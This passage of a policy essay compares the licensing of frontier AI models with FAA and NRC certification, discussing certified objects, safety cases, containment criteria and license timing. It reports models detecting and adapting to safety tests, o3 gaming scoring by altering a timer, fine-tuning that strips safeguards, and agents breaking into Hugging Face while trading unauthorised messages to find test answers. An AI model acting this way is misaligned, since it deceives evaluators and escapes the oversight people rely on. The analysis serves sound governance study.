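A regulator could instead certify a product family, with successive versions under one certificate, as the FAA does with aircraft. Boeing received the 737's type certificate in 1967, and the FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to it. A manufacturer needs a new certificate only if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate the design almost from the beginning. Certifying families avoids a lot of repeated work, but the MAX crashes give reason to worry about how much change one certificate should cover.

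An agent with its tools is the object most closely connected to any damage. Its description would include the files, accounts and programs it can reach, and the actions it can take without asking permission. But customers assemble many agents themselves, so the laboratory may never see the finished product.

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that AI systems have no unique software component that would justify a general license. They run on ordinary hardware and software, and deep neural networks date back to the 1970s, so a broad licensing law would restrict a great deal of ordinary computing. Khlaaf still wants AI companies to apply the methods of nuclear regulation to the parts of high-risk systems. Nuclear regulators control every part of a plant, down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into a disaster.

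Her argument is strong against licensing "AI" in general but weaker against licensing frontier models, which are unusual because of what they can do rather than what they are made from. The FAA likewise certifies an airplane's design, even though the airplane contains plenty of ordinary aluminum.

### One set of weights in four uses

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released on 1 September 2026, are a good test case for defining the certified object. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has filters to prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly.

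A certificate for Fable 5.1's weights would describe only part of the product, which also includes filters and a fallback model. When the filters on the original Fable 5 caught a query, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Customers were therefore using two sets of weights under one name. Paddo reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of the 5.1 release, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. An accurate certificate for the main model's weights could therefore have missed this weakness.

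Testers also need to know which safeguards are active. Fable 5 had one that, without notifying users, made the model less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier model, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. An outside evaluator whose work looked similar might have tested a weakened system without realizing it.

Vetted organizations get access to Mythos 5.1 through two verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic developed the life sciences program with the US government. Since the model's safety depends partly on who uses it, a certificate would have to cover the vetting as well as the software.

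The two versions also perform differently. NewsBricks' *Anthropic Launches Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Models* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Paddo says that Anthropic blames the gap on its cybersecurity filters, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. A third product, Claude Security, also uses Mythos 5.1 and is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The same weights therefore underlie at least three systems with different users and risks.

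**A version that a customer has fine-tuned.** If Anthropic let a bank train the model further on the bank's documents, the weights would change, so a certificate for the exact file would no longer apply. A looser certificate might cover a model that had lost its safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi of Princeton and his colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They found that even harmless training data could weaken the safeguards somewhat.

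Aviation rules divide changes to a certified airplane into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness, and every other change is major. An outside company that makes a major change usually needs a supplemental type certificate for it. An engineer can often tell from the drawings whether a new galley is a minor change, but nobody can reliably tell from ten training examples how seriously they will change a model. A regulator would have to retest the model to find out.

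It is also unclear who would retest the model. Carpenter and Ezell describe a regulator that knows everything about the original model but never sees the modified one. The bank knows how it will use the model, but it probably lacks the laboratory's testers and confidential information about the model's training.

**Many cooperating agents.** A certificate could describe each agent correctly and still miss the dangers of many agents acting together. An airplane's type certificate does not cover what happens when two hundred airplanes converge on Chicago in a thunderstorm. Air traffic controllers, flight rules and collision-avoidance equipment deal with that. Similarly, a test of one Mythos 5.1 agent would not show what a thousand would do if they could exchange messages and divide up the work. In her technical paper, Khlaaf criticizes AI safety methods borrowed from hardware engineering because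 they look for failures one component at a time and miss those that emerge from the whole system. A regulator could limit the number of agents and their communication as a condition of the certificate, but would then need to test groups of agents.

The table sets each candidate against the four uses.

| Certified object | Fable 5.1 with filters | Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers | Fine-tuned by a customer | Many agents |
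|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Covers only how Anthropic made the weights | Same | Omits the customer's training | Omits tools and interaction |
| Weights | Omits the filters and any fallback model | Omits the vetting and remaining safeguards | No longer matches | Matches each agent's model, but omits tools and interaction |
| Deployed system | Matches until a safeguard changes | Needs a separate certificate | Needs a separate certificate | Matches only if testers tried a similar group |
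| Product family | Matches loosely | Matches, but hides the difference from Fable 5.1 | Depends on which changes the family allows | Omits interaction |
| Agent with tools | Matches if the tools are the tested ones | Needs a separate certificate | Needs a separate certificate | Matches each agent, but not the group |

### What copying changes

A production certificate for weights would be almost pointless, because a computer can check a copy by comparing its short digital fingerprint with the original's. If the fingerprints match, the two files are identical for all practical purposes. Weights also don't corrode as aircraft parts can.

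The equipment that runs the weights can still fail. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers and software made some of its models give worse answers, although the weights themselves were sound. A few replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. An AI equivalent of the airworthiness certificate would therefore have to cover each service, including its software and hardware. Certifying every running copy of a model would be unworkable, since a laboratory may start and stop thousands in an hour.

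Controlling where copies of a certified model go is the harder problem. A thief with the complete drawings of a Boeing 737 would still need a factory, suppliers and several thousand skilled workers. Building the airplane for sale would also be illegal without the certificate holder's permission and the FAA's approval of the production. A thief with a model's weights would need only suitable computers to run it. The stolen copy would be identical to the certified file but would lack the filters and monitoring that justified the certificate.

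Refusing a certificate would not remove this danger. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug that fails to reach the market generally sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it for another use. A model that a regulator has rejected as too dangerous is an attractive target for theft. The rules would have to require the laboratory to guard or delete rejected weights, so the model's certificate would depend on the laboratory's security.

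People can also copy a model's abilities without its file. In distillation, a developer collects large numbers of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. iTnews reports that Fable 5 had a filter to detect large-scale attempts at this. A fingerprint would not match a distilled model to the original, so the regulator would have to treat the distilled model as a new object, probably one whose developer had not applied for certification.

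### Approval for a purpose

The FAA approves an airplane design for a category of use. It must find that nothing about the design makes it unsafe for the category the manufacturer has requested. For the "restricted" category, the eCFR lists purposes as specific as crop spraying, fish spotting, cloud seeding and Alaskan fuel hauling, and the FAA can drop ordinary requirements that don't suit the job. A power reactor has essentially one job, at a site whose conditions fall within the range its designers assumed.

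A general-purpose model has no fixed use. Khlaaf thinks this makes it impossible to evaluate the safety of such models as a whole, and she points out that aviation has no standard way to approve a "generic" vehicle for every purpose.

Her solution is an operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars. It is a written description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow, so its domain might include the highway and exclude the rest. For AI, Khlaaf would describe:

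- the application, such as law, health or finance
- the people involved, including users and those whose data the system processes
- the routes by which something could go wrong, such as the training data or the interface
- the legally protected groups that it might harm
- the organization's assets, such as data and computing power

She would then require a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A hospital and an advertising agency using the same model would need separate assessments, because a false statement in a patient's notes has different consequences from one in an advertisement. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar "downstream" view, in which nobody can assess a system's risks or benefits outside its application.

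This is good engineering practice for a hospital or a power company, but it is hard to extend to a chat assistant because someone has to write the domain down. Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) find that this is extremely challenging for complex real-world systems and that the description is often incomplete. They propose working out the domain afterwards from data the developer has already collected. The work is more manageable when the AI has a fixed role, as in aircraft equipment. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out a rigorous way to define the domain for such equipment. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each harm, which a regulator would need to know.

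Somebody must also keep the system inside its domain. Pilots are trained to observe an airplane's limits. Doctors can prescribe a drug for an unapproved purpose, but they need a license to prescribe at all. A chat assistant's users have no such training. The laboratory can block some requests, and Fable 5.1's filters set a rough operating envelope by listing forbidden tasks instead of permitted ones. If Anthropic is right about the Terminal-Bench scores, the filters are also inaccurate enough to interfere with harmless work.

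### Certifying against hazards or certifying the system

One way to certify a general-purpose model is to list the harms that matter most instead of the model's uses. Anthropic's assessment of the 5.1 model takes this approach. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Reaching this judgment did not require predicting how customers would use the model. Anthropic ran its assessment of overall risk on Mythos 5.1, which makes sense because filters might hide a dangerous ability.

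A certificate of this kind would cover only the harms on its list, and its findings could become outdated even if the weights stayed the same. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The FAA similarly had to ask new questions about fuel tanks it had already approved after TWA Flight 800.

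Certifying the deployed system would also cover its filters, fallback model and customer vetting. But it would create many more objects to certify, and they would keep changing. Within weeks of releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had to correct their system card because part of it described an earlier version of the safeguards. A regulator would need something like the FAA's distinction between minor and major changes, or every adjustment to a filter would require an application.

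Aviation offers a way to combine the two approaches, because engines have their own type certificates. A manufacturer applies with a description of the engine's design, its operating characteristics and its proposed limits. Once it has the certificate, it can get approval to install the engine on certificated aircraft. The airplane still needs its own type certificate.

A regulator could treat weights like an aircraft engine, testing them once for the named hazards, with as few safeguards as possible, and attaching limits to the certificate. For example, the weights might have to run behind a biology filter unless the customer had passed a background check. Each deployed system would then need a smaller certificate showing that it respected those limits, and the bank's fine-tuned version would need a supplemental one. This seems better than certifying only the weights or only the deployed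 system, since it avoids repeating the most expensive tests for every product.

### The experiment that would decide it

Certifying a model's weights the way regulators certify an aircraft engine works only if test results for the weights also hold for the systems built from them. Engineers can measure an engine's thrust on a test stand and predict fairly well how it will perform on a wing. Evaluators could check whether AI tests are similarly predictive by testing one set of weights for the same hazards in several forms: with few safeguards, with the usual filters, after a range of ordinary fine-tuning jobs, and as agents working in groups of different sizes.

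If the version with few safeguards were always at least as dangerous as the others, the regulator could rely mainly on a certificate for the weights and keep the certificates for deployed systems brief. If fine-tuned versions or groups of agents regularly showed dangerous behavior that the original tests had missed, the regulator would have to certify the systems themselves and accept a much larger workload. Incident reports would provide further evidence if they recorded whether each failure came from the weights, a safeguard, a customer's change or the interaction of several agents. Anthropic has already published two Terminal-Bench scores for one set of weights, but that benchmark measures usefulness, and a regulator would need the same comparison for danger.

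## Whether there are design standards to certify against

The FAA can certify an aircraft engine because its rules set out in advance what an acceptable engine must do. Reactor designers also start from written requirements. Nobody has written equivalent requirements for frontier models, so a regulator with the power to approve a model would need some other basis for judging it.

### What a design criterion looks like

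The 55 General Design Criteria in the NRC's regulations date from 1971 and cover water-cooled reactors. Criterion 11 requires the core to be designed so that, while the reactor is running at power, a sudden rise in reactivity sets off physical effects that push it back down. In most American reactors, for example, hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, which slows the chain reaction before any equipment responds. At Chernobyl, reactivity rose as the cooling water boiled away, which helped cause the explosion in 1986.

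Other criteria cover the protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Criterion 21 requires that no single failure can disable it. Criterion 23 requires it to fail into a safe state, or another acceptable one, if it loses power. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop in when the electricity fails. These criteria contain few numbers, but other rules supply them. One limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in an accident that drains the cooling water.

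Aviation's structural rules are more numerical. Airliner designers first work out the "limit load", the greatest load they expect in service. For maneuvers, this is usually at least 2.5 times the force of gravity. The structure must bear 1.5 times the limit load for three seconds without breaking, so wings with a limit of 2.5 times the force of gravity must survive 3.75 times. In 1995, Boeing bent a 777's wings until they broke, at 154 percent of the limit load. In a 2006 test, an Airbus A380 wing broke just short of 150 percent, and Airbus had to strengthen the design.

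### One failure in a billion hours

Section 25.1309 of the aviation rules covers an airliner's systems, such as its flight controls and electrical power. It requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault. Under FAA guidance, "extremely improbable" means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours. Regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so each could occur at most once per billion flight hours.

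No single component is that reliable, so designers use backups. Suppose an airplane has two flight-control computers, either of which can fly it, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

This is ten times better than the rule requires. But now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both computers, such as a shared software bug or a leak in the equipment bay. That alone gives:

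10^-5 × 10^-2 = 10^-7

The design is now a hundred times worse than the requirement, although each computer is as reliable as before. Hidden faults have a similar effect. If mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours and nobody can detect a failure between checks, the chance that it is already broken averages about 0.5 percent. The chance of losing both computers is then about 5 × 10^-8 per hour, fifty times too high. Engineers therefore work hard to find shared causes and decide how often to inspect.

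Failure rates for valves and circuit boards come from tests and service records. Software doesn't wear out, and aviation regulators don't ask for its failure rate. Under the main industry standard, DO-178C, developers of the most critical software must trace every piece of code to a written requirement and show that their tests exercise its logic. For a neural network, the lack of requirements to trace is therefore a bigger obstacle to use in an airplane than the lack of a failure rate, which would not by itself keep it out.

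### Why a trained network is different

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn't law* that nobody can directly analyze, specify or audit deep-learning systems against regulations, because their behavior emerges from training rather than intentional design. Nat Purser, who campaigns for mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do.

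Some small networks with a narrow job are exceptions. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford examined networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons and replaced part of a huge table of correct advice. They proved, for whole ranges of positions and speeds, that a network would never give certain kinds of bad advice. A frontier model is vastly larger, and there is no table of correct answers to compare it with. Proving that it "does not help make a biological weapon" would first require a mathematically precise definition of that phrase.

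Measuring a failure rate is also hard. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without one, or roughly 340,000 years. Boeing can't test airplanes for that long. A laboratory could get close to that total by running a million copies of a model for four months, but the result would apply only to situations like the ones in the test. Unlike storms acting on a wing, people deliberately look for a model's weak points and share the attacks that work.

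Multiplying failure probabilities also doesn't work for AI models. Two copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so the second is a poor backup for the first. Different models make better backups, but their errors are still far from independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A laboratory that uses one model to monitor another would have to measure how often they fail together.

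Judge and colleagues still think an expert agency could work, as it has for aviation and nuclear power. They want policymakers to contain the risks of today's opaque models while funding research into AI that engineers can prove safe. In the long run, they expect effective governance to need licensing regimes, formal verification and the power to intervene quickly. This is a sensible research plan, but a law that required formal verification now would amount to a ban on frontier models, and anyone who wants a ban should argue for it openly. Hatz thinks it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy does not suit AI. The poor fit of aviation's one-in-a-billion rule is useful to know for the same reason.

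### How aviation regulators treat machine learning

Aviation regulators have so far been cautious about neural networks in aircraft. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. An applicant would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover them, and check that the system performs well on data it was not trained on. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It leaves generative AI, including chat assistants, for later.

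The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA plans to begin with learned AI in lower-risk uses. The roadmap also warns against personifying AI, because the people who design and operate a system should remain responsible for it. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Its first edition covers only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they are installed in an aircraft.

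Frontier models fall outside most of this because laboratories train them partly by other methods, update them often and sell them for almost any purpose. The industry with the most experience of certifying complicated machines has therefore not worked out how to certify a frontier model.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by using simpler equipment to check a neural network's output. If the network suggests a flight path, a conventional computer can check that the path clears the mountains and take over if it doesn't. The designer can then meet the safety target without knowing the network's failure rate. This works well when a simple program can recognize the danger, as it could if an AI agent tried to contact a forbidden network address. It would not work for a chemistry answer that is harmless to most people but useful to a poisoner.

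### What capability tests can and can't show

Most proposals for approving models rely on capability tests, in which evaluators try to get a model to do something dangerous. Success is good evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the evaluators may have given it poor instructions or too few tools, or it may have behaved differently because it was being tested.

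Unlike an airplane wing, an AI model can often recognize a test and may behave differently because of it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 conversations, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use. Shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. To see whether recognizing a test affects behavior, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some cases. By late 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, OpenAI was saying that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

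Scores also depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only eight of 1,087 attempts at another. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program faster and altered the timer instead. METR counted such attempts as failures, which is reasonable for measuring honest research ability. But a regulator worried about hacking might count them as successes, so a law that set a pass mark would have to specify how to score them.

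Capability tests are still good at showing that a model needs stronger safeguards, but they are much worse at showing that it can do without them.

### Making a case for safety

Britain licenses reactors without a list like the General Design Criteria. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and leaves the company to show, in a safety case, how its plant meets them. By law, the company must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

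ONR's inspectors use published principles with numerical targets. For example, the total chance of a site having an accident that kills 100 or more people should be below one in 100,000 a year, and ideally below one in ten million. The targets are guidance, and a design that meets them can still fail the assessment if a further improvement would be practicable.

Regulators who set goals can still be strict. In 2009 British regulators objected that the computers controlling a proposed reactor, the EPR, were not independent enough of the computers protecting it. The designers, EDF and Areva, added a backup protection system that did not use computers. An American regulator could have raised the same objection under Criterion 24, which requires protection and control to be separate.

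A safety case suits AI because the laboratory can choose its argument. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four in 2024:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The controls around it would stop it.
- It could cause one but can be trusted not to.
- Another AI system that deserves trust has judged it safe.

The first argument is the easiest to test. It is already failing for some hazards, since Anthropic thinks its 5.1 model could help make known biological weapons. The third argument depends on a way to detect hidden aims, and the fourth depends on it even more. For now, most laboratories would have to rely on their controls.

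*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a similar document, a "national security case", which a provider would have to write before deploying a frontier system. After an incident, a government agency would help revise the provider's security and safety procedures. Linking the case to incident response is valuable because an incident may show which part of the original argument was wrong.

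Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. A British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. About 40 percent of the hazards in it were still marked "open" when the contractor presented it as finished. An AI regulator would need people who can find the flaws in a safety case, more than a regulator with fixed criteria does.

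A nuclear safety case also draws on decades of measurements and established engineering codes, where an AI safety case would often have only expert judgment. Asking for a safety case makes the laboratory show where its evidence is weak, but it doesn't produce the missing evidence.

### Standards with the numbers left out

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to an official standard for frontier models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each company defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable. It must then send the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision to release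 the model.

The code requires a safety margin, as the structural rules for airliners do. The airliner margin is set at 1.5, but the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and take account of uncertainty, so two laboratories could choose very different margins and both claim to comply. A more specific requirement may not have been justifiable in 2025, but this one gives an official little to measure.

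Under the hazard scale proposed in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, companies would no longer choose the levels themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels, test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

The proposal has two precedents. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they contain, which inspectors can weigh. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels are less precise but probably a better precedent for AI. They depend more on expert judgment about how a germ spreads, how sick it makes people and whether there is a treatment. Experts could judge AI models in a similar way, but a new model has no history comparable to Ebola's past outbreaks.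 Six months is enough to write a provisional scale, but probably not to find out whether it ranks models correctly.

In a blog post on 30 November, described in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A developer would have to show that its safeguards, starting with its ability to monitor the model, were good enough before going further. Perplexity is easy to calculate and gives a single number, but it measures general ability rather than danger, and it depends on which text the testers choose. It seems more useful for choosing which models to examine closely than for deciding which ones pass.

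The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is working on the narrower problem of grading jailbreaks. Its draft scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four things: how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the technique applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The capability score depends on what attackers can already do by other means, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. The group was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale yet, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

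Other governments are also still writing their standards. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute is expected to publish proposed international technical standards. In California, a November report recommended mandatory state standards, which licensed private verifiers would turn into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The verifiers would therefore decide much of the technical content. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Vaguer standards leave auditors more room to yield to that pressure, which is a good reason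 to adopt the November report's suggestion that officials consider assigning the evaluations themselves.

Precise thresholds don't help much unless someone can tell whether a model will cross them. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft bill sets exact thresholds for deaths and damage, and would require evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. No accepted method exists for estimating whether a model will contribute to 40 deaths or 60. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar gap in OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law, which gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on measuring risk.

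### Approving something new without a standard

If an airplane has a new feature that makes the existing design standards inadequate, the FAA writes "special conditions" for that airplane. These conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. The FAA wrote them in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787.

The outcome was mixed. Boeing had calculated that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed badly within ten days, when the whole 787 fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Boeing's tests had not shown that a short circuit in one cell could spread to the others. Nobody died. The FAA grounded the 787 until Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box.

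The Boeing 787's approval, and its later grounding after battery failures, are a good precedent for approving AI models. A regulator can approve a product without an established standard, but it should expect to be wrong sometimes and must be able to withdraw the product quickly. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the regulator should demand much stronger evidence before allowing an open-weight release.

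The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced in November 2026, would work a little like special conditions. The National Security Agency would review each covered model, and the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying it (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The agency would in effect write the requirements one model at a time. The FAA normally publishes special conditions and invites comments, which makes them useful to the next applicant. An AI agency should do the same wherever secrecy isn't essential.

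Some fixed criteria are also possible now, if they concern the equipment around the model. Several of the General Design Criteria translate fairly directly.

| Reactor criterion | Possible rule for a laboratory running agents |
|---|---|
| No single failure disables the protection system (21) | No single mistake gives an agent under test access to the internet |
| The protection system fails into a safe state (23) | An agent stops if its monitors lose contact with it |
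| Protection is separate from control (24) | The shutdown system runs on computers and accounts that the agent cannot reach |
| Two independent ways to control reactivity, of different design (26) | Two ways to stop an agent, at least one of which does not depend on an AI model |

An inspector could check all four criteria without understanding the model's weights, for example by disconnecting a monitor and watching what happens. The first would have been useful in September 2026, when a single network misconfiguration gave an internal OpenAI model limited access to the internet. The criteria address the kind of accident that laboratories had repeatedly that year, though they would not stop a customer from misusing a model.

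A safety case is the better choice for the model's own abilities and tendencies. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision and replacing them with specific rules as knowledge improves. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty about what to do, but they adapt less well than principles, go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. That is a lot to assume of an agency with few experts, which is why they also want governments to build up expertise urgently.

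A regulator with weak standards can therefore still grant approval, but not the kind an airliner gets. It could not honestly certify that a frontier model is safe or state its failure rate. It could find that a laboratory's containment meets fixed criteria and that its safety case is good enough for a particular release to particular users for a limited time. If the evidence were inconclusive, the regulator would grant a narrower permission or none.

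A safety-case regime gives officials more discretion than one based on fixed criteria. Such discretion was already a problem in June 2026, when the government had published no criteria. American courts may also insist on clear standards if they treat models as speech. Published reasons and an appeal would help, but a safety-case regime would probably still be more vulnerable in court. This is another reason to turn principles into rules as soon as the evidence allows.

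### Testing the evaluators

The case for approval would be much stronger if evaluators could show that they can find dangerous models without being told which ones are dangerous. Anthropic published a small test of this in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. This suggests that a licensing law should give evaluators access to weights and training data, though a test with four teams and one planted flaw is too small to establish how often evaluators would succeed.

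A regulator could run the same kind of test regularly, with dozens of altered models and some normal ones. It would measure how many flaws evaluators found, how often they raised false alarms, and whether two teams with the same model reached the same conclusion. Before each release, evaluators could also record their estimates of how likely each kind of incident was. After a year or two, the regulator could compare those estimates with what had happened. Ziosi and her co-authors describe California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules, and incident reports under laws like it could supply the data.

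If evaluators found most of the planted flaws and their forecasts were roughly right, the regulator could start to set pass marks. If they missed many flaws, or if models they had called safe kept causing serious incidents, a favorable evaluation would be a poor reason to approve anything. The regulator would then have to rely on the containment criteria and restrict who could use the most capable models, however well they scored.

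## Whether the license must come before training, internal use or release

The timing of a license matters as much as its conditions. Containment rules that apply only once a laboratory releases a model do little good, because the model may already have run on the laboratory's computers for months. In 2026 several AI models broke into outside systems while their makers were still testing or training them. Reactors and aircraft need government permission long before anyone sells electricity or tickets.

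### When the NRC and the FAA step in

Under the older nuclear route, a power company may clear land and put up fences without the NRC's permission, but it needs a construction permit before it lays safety-related foundations. The NRC can grant the permit for an unfinished design if it is reasonably sure that the company will resolve the open safety questions before the plant is complete. Under either route, the company needs the NRC's consent again before it loads fuel.

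The NRC draws a line at fuel loading because a reactor without fuel can't have a nuclear accident. It can also license a plant for tests at up to 5 percent of full power before the federal government has reviewed local evacuation plans, since a reactor at low power builds up far less radioactive material. The Shoreham plant on Long Island got a license for low-power tests in 1985. Local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant never went into commercial service. The Long Island Power Authority then had to dismantle a reactor that the tests had made radioactive.

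A new airplane has to fly before the FAA certifies its design, because the manufacturer needs flight tests to show that the design complies. Section 21.191 of the aviation rules therefore lets the FAA issue experimental certificates for research, showing compliance and several other purposes. An applicant doing research must describe the experiment, estimate how long it will take or how many flights it needs, and say where the flights will take place.

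The FAA restricts these flights fairly tightly. Pilots must test over open water or sparsely populated land, in light air traffic, and must stay inside an assigned area until they have shown that the airplane is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics. They may use the airplane only for the purpose on the certificate and may not carry passengers or cargo for pay. Before the official tests for a type certificate, the manufacturer must also show that the structure complies with the rules, finish the necessary ground tests, and give the crew a way to bail out.

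Keeping a machine for your own use doesn't exempt you from licensing in either industry. Universities need NRC licenses for research reactors that sell no electricity. A new jet poses the same danger to people on the ground whoever owns it, and a manufacturer that used one only to fly its own executives to meetings would need an ordinary airworthiness certificate, because business travel isn't an experimental purpose.

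### Where training and internal use fit

Training a frontier model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and takes no actions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, often with software tools, and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score.

Pretraining is like building a reactor. A permit at this stage could cover precautions that must be ready early, such as protecting the weights from theft. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Reinforcement learning with tools is more like loading the fuel, because the model can then affect other computers if its containment fails.

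Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities is like a test flight. Using it internally for ordinary work, such as writing the laboratory's software, is like flying executives in the company jet, and releasing it to the public is like selling tickets. A laboratory may do several of these things at once with versions of the same model, so an AI regulator would have to tie permissions to activities more than to dates.

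### Three sets of incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI (2026) first said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it clarified that the second was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to the prototype and a smaller part to Sol agents, which copied some private test data into a public dataset. Sol had gone on general sale on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face's servers began, but OpenAI was testing it with weaker safeguards than customers got.

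The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed in unauthorized messages to each other.

OpenAI had several warnings. The first appeared on 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, the security team fixed the faults it had found and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance.

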